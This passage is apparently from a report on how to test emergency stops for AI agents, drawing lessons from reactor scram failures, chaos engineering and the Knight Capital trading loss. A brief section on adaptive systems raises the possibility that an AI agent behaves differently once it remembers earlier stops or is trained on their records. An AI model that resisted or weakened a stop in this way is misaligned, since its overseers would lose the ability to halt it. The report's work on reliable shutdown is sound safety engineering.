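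If the retailer has two routes, it should test them at different times. *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Golay, 2005), compares testing two redundant components one right after the other with testing each halfway between the other's tests. The evenly spaced schedule cuts the average probability that both have independent faults by about three eighths. It also halves the time a shared fault can stay hidden, provided a test of either component would reveal it. Westinghouse plants get these benefits by alternating tests between trains.

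### Harm that tests do

A test can also cause an unneeded shutdown, wear out the equipment or leave it in the wrong state. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) proposes comparing the risk from faults that a test finds with the risk that the test creates. The test is worth doing only if it removes more risk than it adds.

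A study of 30 boiling water reactors in 1985 found 197 events that caused or required a scram. Six of these happened during tests of the system that protects the turbine from spinning too fast, and three during tests of the valves that isolate the main steam lines. In one of the valve tests, at Quad Cities 2, the operators meant to close a valve by 10%, but a limit switch failed and the valve closed completely. A partial test can therefore turn into a full one by accident, so an operator who runs partial tests on a live system should be ready for the whole system to stop.

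Kim and colleagues calculated that testing the steam valves more often than every 54 days would do more harm than good, and noted that some plants tested them more often than that. The estimate is based on three events in one year, so the true threshold could be far from 54 days.

They also studied wear in emergency diesel generators, which supply a plant when the grid fails. In their model, monthly tests had a net benefit for the first 61 tests after an overhaul, or about five years. After that, the wear from testing outweighed the benefit of finding faults. With quarterly tests, the net benefit lasted for 111 tests, or about 28 years. Wear is a much smaller concern for the refund agent, because revoking a credential doesn't make the next revocation less likely to work.

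Accidental shutdowns are a concern for AI services, as they are for reactors. In *Determination of the Optimal Surveillance Test Interval for Shutdown System Number 1*, Cho and Jiang (2006) modelled how often to test one trip signal in a CANDU reactor. Testing more often finds faults sooner but also causes more unneeded trips, after which the plant may lose the electricity it needs for cooling. The calculated risk of core damage was lowest at 61 one-hour tests a year, but meeting the target for the channels' availability took about 72. An operator who looked only at the chance of the shutdown failing would therefore test somewhat more often than is best for safety.

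An AI operator can include this harm in C. If each full trip test of the large AI service had a 1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, the expected cost of a test would double to $100,000, and the best interval would rise from 52 to 73 days.

People also make mistakes during tests. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* models two kinds, leaving a good system in a bad state and passing a bad system as good. They affect the calculation differently:

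- If the retailer leaves the path disabled after one test in a hundred, and only the next test reveals it, the average unavailability rises by about one percentage point whatever the interval. That would nearly double the 1.1% at the best interval. Testing more often doesn't help, but a separate check that someone has restored the path does.
- If each test has a one-in-five chance of missing a fault that it ought to reveal, a fault survives for an extra quarter of an interval on average. The unavailability from hidden faults rises by half, from rT/2 to 3rT/4. Here more frequent tests do help, unless the test misses the same fault every time, in which case the problem is coverage.

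Golay considers human errors typically the most important of these effects.

### What a run of successful tests proves

Suppose the retailer wants to show that its stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The retailer therefore needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

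If a shutdown mechanism passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. A year of successful weekly tests therefore shows only that it is below about 6%. Showing that it is below about 0.1% would take 3,000 successful tests, or 58 years of weekly testing.

Nuclear plants can pool their records. Eide and colleagues found no mechanical or electrical failures of the kind described above in 13,546 trip breaker openings. By the same calculation, the probability of such a failure is below about 1 in 4,500. A cloud provider could similarly pool stop tests from thousands of customers, but the result would cover only the parts of the path that those customers share, so it wouldn't show whether one retailer had entered the right agent name.

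The retailer could also script 3,000 stops and restarts of the agent in a weekend, but these trials would not be independent in the way the calculation requires. If the shutdown path worked on Saturday morning, it would very probably work that afternoon, because little would have changed. The trials might reveal a fault that occurs at random in one stop out of 500, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether the path will still work in March.

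A test every eight days can't prove a very low failure probability, but it is still useful because it stops most hidden faults from lasting longer than eight days. The benefit in the earlier formulas comes from limiting how long faults last.

### Testing after changes instead of by the calendar

A constant fault rate is a reasonable assumption for relays and valves, which corrode and stick over time. Software doesn't age this way. If nothing in the program or its surroundings changes, a stop command that worked last month should work today. The command breaks when someone renames the agent, gives it a second set of credentials or moves it to a new platform.

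*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) offers some evidence for this difference. Of 43 failures of digital controls that US plants reported to the NRC between 2016 and 2023, 20 involved software. In a larger industry database, ageing was the most common known cause of hardware failures, while the known causes of software failures included programming, configuration and setpoint errors. But the database gives no cause for 61% of the software failures and 89% of the hardware ones. The data also come from reactor controls, which change far less often than an AI service. They fit the argument for testing after changes, but that argument rests mainly on how software works.

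Suppose the retailer makes 50 relevant changes a year, each with a 1% chance of breaking the stop. The average fault rate is still 0.5 a year. With one-hour tests every eight days, the retailer runs about 46 tests a year and the stop is unavailable 1.1% of the time. If it instead runs a one-hour test immediately after each change, it runs 50 tests a year and the stop is unavailable about 0.6% of the time, nearly all of it because of the tests. The share due to hidden faults falls from about 0.5% to less than 0.01%, because the retailer finds each fault within about an hour.

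A change is relevant if it could affect any stage of the shutdown path. That includes changes to the agent's permissions and tools, the platform, the monitor, and the list of people who receive alerts. For a cooperative stop, a new version of the model or its instructions is also relevant.

The retailer still needs to schedule tests, since some changes happen without its knowledge. The cloud provider may alter its platform, a security certificate may expire, or the only engineer who knows the procedure may leave. If such events cause a fifth of the faults, the best interval between tests for finding them is about 17 days. Any test after a known change also checks for these faults, so the retailer needs an extra test only when 17 days have passed without any test.

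For the large AI service, a full trip test after each of 50 changes would cost $2.5 million a year, far more than the total at the 52-day interval. A better plan is to run a cheap partial test after every change and a full trip test less often. If the partial tests promptly catch 80% of the faults, the full tests only have to find the rest, and the best interval between full tests grows from 52 to about 115 days. A major change, such as a move to a new cloud provider, would still be a reason to run a full test early.

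### Systems that adapt

The 3,000-trial calculation also requires the failure probability to be the same in every trial. A relay's chance of sticking hardly depends on recent tests. But an AI agent may remember earlier stops, its developer may use records of the tests in training, and the supplier may replace the model. Each of these can change how likely the agent is to halt when asked, so 3,000 successes with one model don't establish a failure probability for its successor. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do react differently to interruption, and testers can't assume that they don't.

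Enforced stops depend less on the model, so evidence about them should remain more reliable after a model update. It may still lose some reliability, because a new model might start more background processes than the old one, and the stop command might not reach all of them.

Another problem, which also affects ordinary software, is that the formulas multiply the demand rate by the average unavailability. This is correct only if demands arrive independently of the state of the path. They did not in the case of the AWS customer's runaway agent, where the loop that made the stop necessary also delayed an update and a shutdown. Suppose that a stop fails 1% of the time on a quiet agent but 20% of the time on a looping one, and that half of all real demands involve loops. The stop would then fail in about one demand in ten, however many times it had worked on a quiet agent. The retailer would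 have to test the stop on a busy agent to discover this.

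## Reactor incidents: faults that scrams exposed and harm that tests did

Two American reactors failed to scram properly in the early 1980s. Neither failure hurt anyone. The NRC investigated both closely, so we know in unusual detail what earlier tests had missed.

### Browns Ferry 3: a fault that appeared only when all the rods moved

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, were shutting the reactor down to repair a feedwater leak. They lowered the power to about a third and pressed the manual scram buttons, the normal next step. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but on the east side, 76 of the reactor's 185 rods stopped partway, and some barely moved.

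The operators tried to insert the remaining rods by the ordinary method, but an interlock that enforces a set order of rod movements at low power blocked every attempt. They had no written procedure for a partial scram. So they reset the scram, waited, and scrammed again, as the NRC's inspection report describes:

| Scram | Time | Pause since the last reset | Rods still partly out |
|---|---|---|---|
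| First | 01:31 | – | 76 |
| Second | 01:37 | 94 seconds | 59 |
| Third | 01:39 | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth | 01:45 | 160 seconds | 0 |

The first scram had already stopped the chain reaction overall, and the inspectors found no fuel damage.

The pauses helped because they let water drain. Each drive pushes out about three quarters of a gallon of water as its rod moves, plus whatever leaks past its seals. The pipework on each side of the reactor should have about 300 gallons of empty space to receive this water. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, calculated that the east side had only about 40 gallons of space left before the first scram. That was too little for about 90 rods but ample for one, so single-rod tests would have succeeded every time. So would a test of the trip signal or the valves, since lights on the control panel showed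 that the valves had opened for every rod.

The level switches that should have tripped the reactor before this pipework filled were in a separate tank on the west side. Water from the east side had to reach the tank through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe, and the tank could empty faster than that pipe could fill it, so the east pipework could fill while the switches stayed dry. The four switches that trip the reactor worked properly when technicians checked them after the incident, but no test of the switches would have revealed that they were in the wrong place.

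Investigators never established why the water had collected. They cut into the pipes and found no blockage. The reactor had last scrammed on 7 June, so the water had probably been there for three weeks at most. A yearly full trip test would have caught it only if the test happened to fall within those weeks.

Five days after the incident, the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) told the operators of similar reactors to check the pipework for water within three days. It also told them to scram each running reactor twice within 20 days, once by hand and once automatically, at normal temperature and pressure and with more than half of the rods fully withdrawn. Operators at Browns Ferry 3 reported to the NRC that they set off the automatic scram by disabling one power monitor in each trip system. According to Lanik, the NRC learned from the tests that followed at Dresden 3 and Browns Ferry 1 how much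 the drainage depended on air getting into the pipework, and it then required a permanently open vent.

This is strong evidence that a full scram can reveal what partial tests miss. But the NRC responded by requiring operators to monitor the pipework for water, rather than by making full scrams routine. Monitoring is easy and can run all the time. The NRC also had the level switches moved to where they would detect the water. According to the NRC's *Issue 41 BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems*, plants were due to finish the permanent changes in 1985.

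NRC analysts also found a related fault on paper, without tripping a reactor, but nobody had looked for it until a real scram went wrong. If the air pressure that holds the scram valves shut fell partway, the valves could leak up to about 370 gallons a minute into the pipework without moving the rods noticeably. At that rate, the pipework on both sides would fill in less than two minutes, and the reactor could no longer scram. In January 1981, the NRC ordered an automatic scram on low air pressure.

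The retailer that runs the refund agent could have the same kind of fault. Ending one agent session at a time might always work, but ending 200 at once could overload the system that saves their open cases.

### Salem 1: a manual trip that hid a failed automatic one

On 25 February 1983, an automatic signal failed to open either trip breaker at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. NRC inspectors arrived the next day and began asking questions. The plant's staff then checked a computer printout and found that both breakers had also failed on 22 February, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983). *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, by NRC staff, describes the failures as the first time a US commercial reactor had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

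Nobody had noticed the defect in the automatic trip on 22 February because the operators had tripped the reactor by hand that day too, so the rods fell and the shutdown looked normal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* recounts that the staff then restarted the reactor with its automatic trip still defective.

At that time, an automatic trip only cut the voltage to the undervoltage coil. The manual button worked because it also powered the shunt coil, which could open a breaker even if its undervoltage device had jammed. This is why the standard breaker test now operates each coil separately.

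The NRC's inquiries after Salem soon led to the discovery of more failures. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 85-02* (Foley, Dean and Hennick, 1988) reports that by 11 March, tests of the undervoltage devices at San Onofre in California had found four more breakers that wouldn't open. These breakers came from a different manufacturer. The NRC had also known of similar failures at several other plants since the 1970s.

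Separate tests were not enough at Salem. Staff were already testing each breaker's undervoltage device every two months and operating the breakers weekly with the shunt coil. Both breakers also worked during real trips on 20 February, two days before they failed. The devices were sticking, and a sticking part can work one time and jam the next. After the second failure, workers lubricated all but one of the failed devices and could not make the lubricated ones fail again. The remaining device was later damaged, so investigators couldn't examine it. The simple formula for test intervals assumes that a test reveals any fault that is present, which was not true at Salem.

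The tests may also have contributed to the failure. The NRC considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause, made worse by a lack of lubrication. It also listed damage to the latch from vibration each time the breaker operated. Some of this use was testing, although the NRC doesn't separate its effect from that of real trips. The plant's owner wanted to continue the weekly shunt-coil tests, but the NRC made it test monthly instead.

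Maintenance may also have contributed to the February failures. In January 1983, a breaker at the neighbouring Salem 2 failed to open in a real trip. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the devices at Salem 1 without following the manufacturer's latest recommendations, and the NRC listed corrosion from improper lubrication among the possible causes.

An NRC task force examined what Salem meant for other plants in its report NUREG-1000. The NRC issued the resulting requirements in July as *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), also called Generic Letter 83-28. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor should scram but doesn't.) Before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, operators now had to establish why it had happened and how the safety equipment had responded. They also had to test safety equipment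 after maintenance. At Westinghouse plants like Salem, they had to wire the automatic signal to both coils, so that one jammed device would no longer prevent an automatic scram.

The letter's enclosure, which Foley and colleagues reprint, required operators to test the two devices separately while the reactor was running. Operators also had to justify their test intervals, taking into account wear from testing, mistakes during tests and the loss of redundancy while a test is under way. The NRC therefore asked for more thorough tests without assuming that more frequent ones would be better.

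At a meeting about NUREG-1000, one of the NRC's advisers objected to the rewiring. The adviser pointed out that the task force blamed poor maintenance and management, and asked how a second automatic trip device would address that problem. The question was fair, because a badly run plant can neglect two devices as easily as one. But better maintenance alone soon proved insufficient.

On 29 October 1985, Cook 2 in Michigan tripped from about 80% power. One of its two breakers didn't open, but the other did, and the rods fell. The manufacturer had refurbished both breakers four months earlier and fitted new undervoltage devices. The failed device had operated about 75 times, although life tests had suggested replacing such devices after 1,250 operations. Five days later, the second breaker's device failed a test of its strength. Cook 2 had not yet connected its automatic signal to the shunt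 coils, so the plant had come close to repeating the failure at Salem.

The strength test improved on simply opening the breaker. The bar that releases the breaker needs a push of up to 30 ounces, and a good undervoltage device delivers at least 50. Technicians hang a 20-ounce weight on the bar and check whether the device can still lift it. A device that has weakened to 35 ounces would pass an ordinary test but fail this one, so the operator learns of the problem before the breaker jams. The NRC ordered the plants that still lacked the second automatic device to run this test within a week, before any lubrication that might hide a fault, and to get three successes in a row.

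The retailer could likewise test its stop while the agent is handling several times its normal load. After a real stop, it should check whether the stop message or the revoked credentials halted the agent.

### Ignalina and Chernobyl: a known fault and an unrelated test

The rods at Browns Ferry and Salem failed to go in when they should have. Soviet RBMK reactors posed a different danger, because inserting the rods could briefly raise the power.

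*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains the mechanism. Most control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, above 1.25 metres of water. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with about three at an American boiling water reactor.

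Engineers discovered this in 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania. A translated letter on Forgotten Chernobyl, a private website, gives the measurements. Lowering the 24 emergency rods raised the reactivity by 0.03β, where β is the fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay after fission. If reactivity exceeds 1β, the chain reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The increase at Ignalina was about 3% of that threshold. According to the letter, earlier rod measurements at Chernobyl 3 and 4 had shown slightly smaller increases.

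The test had found a dangerous design fault, but under conditions in which its effect was small. The size of the effect depended on how power was distributed in the core and how the operators were running the reactor. According to the IAEA, the reactor's chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes, but didn't make them. Restrictions on withdrawing the rods completely never came into force either. Many people apparently believed that the conditions that would make the effect important would never arise.

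On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl 4 were testing a turbine generator, not the scram. They wanted to see whether the generator could keep powering some of the cooling pumps as it slowed down after losing its steam. The preparations had left the reactor at low power with most of its rods withdrawn, a state in which extra steam in the core would raise the power further.

The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods to remain in the core. The reactor was below this minimum by 1 a.m., but the operators probably didn't know. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and had become unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the limit was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that it affected the reactor's safety in a more basic way.

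According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, an operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

It is still uncertain how much the scram contributed. Another explanation is that the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core and the extra steam started the surge. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" but listed pump trouble and a broken fuel channel as other faults that could have started much the same accident. The operators had blocked an automatic trip that would have acted when the turbine stopped, and the advisers' 1986 report said this trip would have saved the reactor. They withdrew that conclusion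 once they knew what the rods could do.

Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence that scram tests are dangerous, but better evidence of the risks of live tests in general. The turbine test put the reactor into a state that the operators had hardly any experience controlling. The test plan also allowed them to disable the emergency core cooling, which stayed disabled while the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. The IAEA's advisers thought this did not affect the accident, but saw it as a sign that safety was a low priority at the plant.

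An AI company could make a similar mistake while testing something other than its emergency stop. If engineers switched off the refund agent's spending limit to test a new payment system, the agent might malfunction in a way the stop had never handled. Before any such test, someone should decide which readings would end it and make sure the staff can see them in time.

### Hanbit 1: a rod test that exceeded its limit

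On 10 May 2019, operators at Hanbit 1 in South Korea were measuring how strongly a group of control rods affected the reactor, during checks before it returned to service. They withdrew the rods too far, and heat output rose to about 18% of full power, above the test limit of 5%.

South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission found that the staff had miscalculated the effect of withdrawing the rods. Someone who had no operator's licence had moved the rods without proper supervision. The operators quickly reinserted them and the power fell. But the plant's rules required them to shut the reactor down immediately, and they didn't do so until almost 12 hours later.

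This was also a live test, though not of the scram. Unlike at Chernobyl, the automatic protection was still in service, and the plant's owner said it would have tripped the reactor at 25% power. That made the consequences of the mistake much less serious. The delay is harder to excuse, since the operators could see they had passed this limit, while those at Chernobyl could not see they had passed theirs. Rules for ending a test early are more dependable if they take effect automatically.

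### How often do tests cause trips?

When a reactor test does harm, it usually just causes an unneeded shutdown. On 3 August 1979, a voltage spike in a second protection channel shut down Turkey Point 4 in Florida from full power while technicians were testing the protection system, according to the NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979). Operators of Westinghouse plants such as this one later reduced this risk by bypassing a channel under test instead of tripping it.

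In the 1985 study of 30 American boiling water reactors, the nine events during turbine and steam valve tests made up just under 5% of the total and came to about one event a year for every three reactors. Other kinds of test can also cause trips, so the share for all testing was probably higher.

These figures are old and cover one type of reactor. Plants now run many tests less often, which should reduce the number of trips they cause. The share could still have risen if trips from other causes fell faster. An operator deciding whether to run a test needs the number of trips per test, which the share doesn't provide.

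The incidents at Browns Ferry, Salem, Chernobyl and Hanbit don't provide that number either. Investigators wrote about them because something had gone wrong, but didn't write about thousands of uneventful tests. None of the four began with a deliberate full-scram test, but plants run so few of those tests from power that this is weak evidence that they are safe. AI operators could avoid this gap by logging every stop test, including uneventful ones, and any outage or failed restart that followed.

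## Deliberate failures in live software and trading systems

Nuclear operators rarely trip a running reactor as a test, so their records provide little evidence of how often such tests do harm. Some internet companies have more experience with live tests, because for well over a decade they have deliberately broken parts of their own services while customers were using them.

Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of its servers at random. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Netflix's engineers now design every service to survive the loss of a server. The paper calls the wider practice *chaos engineering*.

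Chaos Monkey shuts down servers so that engineers can find out whether customers will notice. Nobody doubts that the servers will stop, so the test covers the fallback and very little of the rest of the shutdown path. Larger exercises at Google and Meta cover more of that path, including the alerts and the people who respond to them.

### How Netflix runs an experiment

Basiri and colleagues start by choosing a measure of a system's normal state. For Netflix this is the number of videos that start playing each second, which rises and falls so regularly over a day that engineers recognise an unusual drop. The researchers predict that this number will stay normal despite a particular failure, and then try to disprove the prediction.

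Their example is the service that records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should still be able to play a film from the beginning. To check, the engineers make the service fail for a small group of viewers and compare them with a second group for whom it still works. If fewer videos start in the first group, the engineers have found a weakness.

Netflix engineers run these experiments on the live service partly because it is too large to copy in full. They would still want live experiments if they had a full copy, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones and the copy's network settings would differ. They repeat the experiments because Netflix changes its code or settings hundreds of times a day, so results soon become outdated. Chaos Monkey runs continuously on weekdays. About once a month, engineers rehearse the loss of one of the three regions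 where Netflix rents servers from Amazon. They can't switch off an Amazon region, so they redirect Netflix customers away from it as if it had failed.

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe a later system with stricter safeguards. In their example, 1% of users experience the failure and another 1% serve as the control group. Four rules limit the harm:

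- Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, when engineers are at work.
- All the experiments running at one time may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region.
- An experiment stops automatically if it harms customers too much.
- No experiment runs while engineers are moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

An AI operator could borrow all four for a staged live test, but the automatic stop is hard to build. Netflix's main monitoring data were typically five minutes old, so the engineers set up a separate count of successful and failed video starts that updated every second. The error counts were also noisy, because one faulty device that kept retrying could raise the count for its whole group. The engineers had to raise the threshold substantially to avoid false alarms, but a higher threshold allows a real problem to do more damage before the experiment ends.

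The experiments revealed several badly chosen time limits, and some services that were more important than their owners had intended. But the engineers found other inconsistent time limits just by displaying the settings together on one screen. The automated system also skipped components that had no fallback or whose failure was known to hurt customers, so it mostly tested failures that the engineers expected Netflix to survive.

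A successful experiment could also give false reassurance. Netflix coped well when engineers made one service return errors, but it still had an incident in which all of that service's servers were missing from the directory other services use to find them. The experiment had tested only one of the ways the service could fail.

Limiting an experiment to 1% of users makes it safer but less complete. If a retailer stopped its AI refund agent for 1% of customers, it wouldn't learn whether its staff could take over everyone's cases at once.

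### Deliberate failures in groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to AI agents, so far mostly in test set-ups. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents against simulated versions of the faults they would meet in live service. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that inserts faults into calls to the language model, calls to other software and messages between agents. The tool doesn't yet cover faults in the agents' memory or coordination.

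*MA-Mesh* (2026) comes closest to an enforced stop. In its "Agent Chaos" scenario, the researchers forcibly interrupt selected agents mid-task and examine how well the group copes. As with Chaos Monkey, they assume the interruption works. This kind of experiment could show the retailer whether other agents duplicate refunds that the stopped agent had half finished, but not whether the retailer's stop command reaches the agent.

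There are good reasons to do this work in simulation first. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live service. In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same fault hundreds of times.

AI may also make the tests cheaper. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents carry out the whole experiment cycle on Kubernetes services. Under the square-root formula for test intervals, an operator should test twice as often if each test costs a quarter as much.

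### Google's company-wide disaster tests

Google runs an annual exercise called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), which lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how it grew from small, safe tests of individual services. The first major outage Google staged was the loss of its main source-code servers, which exposed several critical functions that depended on those servers and had no copy elsewhere.

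The testers then simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and actually took down a data centre in the area. Some teams moved their services onto their office computers, but this failed because the testers had also disconnected the headquarters. The loss of the data centre also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their computers.

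Many of the other problems concerned people and procedures. Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency alerts, but the outage had also affected the system for redirecting them. A system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, but it was useless there because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could name other approvers.

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. When staff at a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without the usual approvers, none of them knew about the emergency spending procedure, and one offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

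A test of the stop command alone would miss faults like these. The retailer's engineer might have a working stop button but need permission from a manager who is on holiday, and perhaps only that manager can appoint a deputy. A rehearsal that deliberately excluded the manager would reveal this without stopping the agent.

Krishnan gives no numerical limit at which a test must end. Experts from several teams review each test beforehand, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. If something unforeseen happens during the exercise, staff in a command centre reverse the test or fix the problem. A service can be exempt if its team already knows it would fail, since nobody would learn anything new from the outage.

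Despite these precautions, the exercises caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue, although Krishnan doesn't say how often or how much. In one exercise, the system that pages engineers turned out to be in a building that the testers had switched off. When they restored it, thousands of delayed messages arrived together, and engineers couldn't tell the real alerts from the test ones. An AI operator should therefore make sure that a stop test can't block or obscure real emergency alerts.

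Some precautions also make a test easier than an emergency. DiRT has the right experts available at short notice, and Netflix runs its experiments during office hours. Neither arrangement tests whether a lone engineer on call at 3 a.m. would know what to do.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Facebook had been running live failure tests for years before its services went down on 4 October 2021. According to a 2018 summary of *Maelstrom*, a company paper describing the tests, engineers moved live traffic away from parts of the system several times a week. Every quarter they also held a "storm", a test of recovery from the total loss of a data centre.

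The outage lasted about six hours, Meta's Francois Richard recalled in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). According to Facebook (2021), it began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. Someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

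That bug was a hidden fault in safety equipment, like a jammed trip breaker. The company declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the tool, so outsiders can't judge whether a simple test with a forbidden command would have exposed the bug.

A second safety mechanism then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that turn its web names into numerical addresses. A server that loses contact with the data centres stops advertising its location to the internet, because the loss suggests that its connection is faulty. This makes sense when one site has a problem, but on 4 October all the sites lost contact and withdrew at once, so nobody outside could find Facebook. Testing one site at a time would have shown the mechanism working correctly.

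Engineers couldn't connect to the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the backup were down. Many of their internal tools had also stopped working. Some engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strong physical security slowed them further.

Facebook credits the storm drills with giving its engineers the experience to bring services back gradually after the outage, and no further system-wide failure followed. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. But no drill had ever taken down the backbone, and even frequent live tests cover only the failures that someone thought to include.

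The retailer's engineer might need the company network to log in and revoke the agent's credentials. If the agent's malfunction overloads that network, the engineer can't do either. A useful test would have the engineer stop the agent without the usual tools.

### Cutting the power to a whole region

Meta has since gone further, with tests described in its *lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026). Engineers cut the power to an entire region, a group of data-centre buildings that share power and network connections. They take no protective action beforehand, because a real power failure might come without warning.

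Meta first tested power loss in new regions that were not yet in service and in "shadow" regions that replicate real ones, then in the newest and smallest live regions. It then cut the power to large live regions, including some that ran AI workloads. @Scale (2023), an engineering conference site, reports that Meta has run power-loss tests regularly since the winter of 2022. Until 2026 the tests mostly covered storage and databases, and Meta is now extending them to regions that serve live customer traffic.

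The engineers found one fault that applies directly to stopping AI systems. When a region loses power, Meta signals its services to shut down. The signals also shut down the services that manage shutdowns, so some other services never received their signal and the system couldn't clean them up.

A company that orders all its AI agents to stop could have the same problem if one of those agents, or a program in the same group, has to pass on the order. Meta solved this by letting the managing services ignore power-related shutdown signals. That is reasonable for a power failure, but in an AI emergency, any program exempt from the general stop would need a separate stop with its own tests.

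### Do live tests make services more reliable?

Many companies have described their own live failure tests. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, for example, describes a test at Dropbox. These reports are good evidence that live tests find real faults, but much weaker evidence that the tests make the companies' outages fewer or shorter.

Few controlled comparisons exist between companies that run such tests and companies that don't. They would also be hard to interpret, because a company that can safely switch off a data centre probably has spare capacity and skilled engineers, and would be more reliable even without the tests. Netflix's control groups measure how one failure affects viewers, but not the effect of the whole testing programme, which remains unknown.

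Engineers' judgements deserve some weight. In an account of a later incident (@Scale, 2026), Meta engineers wrote that the incident would have been "substantially worse" if they hadn't built and tested their recovery tools beforehand. They had used the tools, so they were in a good position to judge. But they had also built them, which may have biased them, and nobody can observe how the incident would have gone without them.

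Companies are also more likely to publicize drills that go well, since an article about one can impress customers and future employees, and they have good reason to keep quiet about drills that cause long outages. Google's admission that it lost revenue is useful partly because such admissions are unusual.

A company that says it practices chaos engineering may not be experimenting on its live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found surprisingly few sources that discussed running experiments in production, although this is one of the field's founding principles. Some of the reported benefits may therefore come from tests on copies of those systems.

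A company with hundreds of similar services could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. It could choose half of them at random for regular live tests and compare the two halves' outages after a year, including any caused by the tests.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Trading programs are more like the refund agent than a streaming service is, because they can lose money with every action. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its order system malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

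The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of its code, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and didn't retest it. Nobody noticed the fault for seven years because nobody ran the code.

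In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the new orders arrived on 1 August, that server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit.

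Knight also had no procedure for halting the order system when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight might have learned from a rehearsal that nobody knew when to disconnect the system. But finding the technical faults didn't require a live test. The SEC concluded that retesting the old code in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and a test on a copy would have been enough. Testing a copy would probably not have revealed the server that the technician missed, because the error was in the live installation. A second technician could have found that error by checking the servers, without stopping anything.

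Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of a test. In October 2011, it used artificial data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and did not restore the system properly afterwards. When the market opened on Monday, one trading desk mistakenly continued to use the artificial data.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the SEC's press release (2013), this was the agency's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

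### What EU rules require of a trading kill switch

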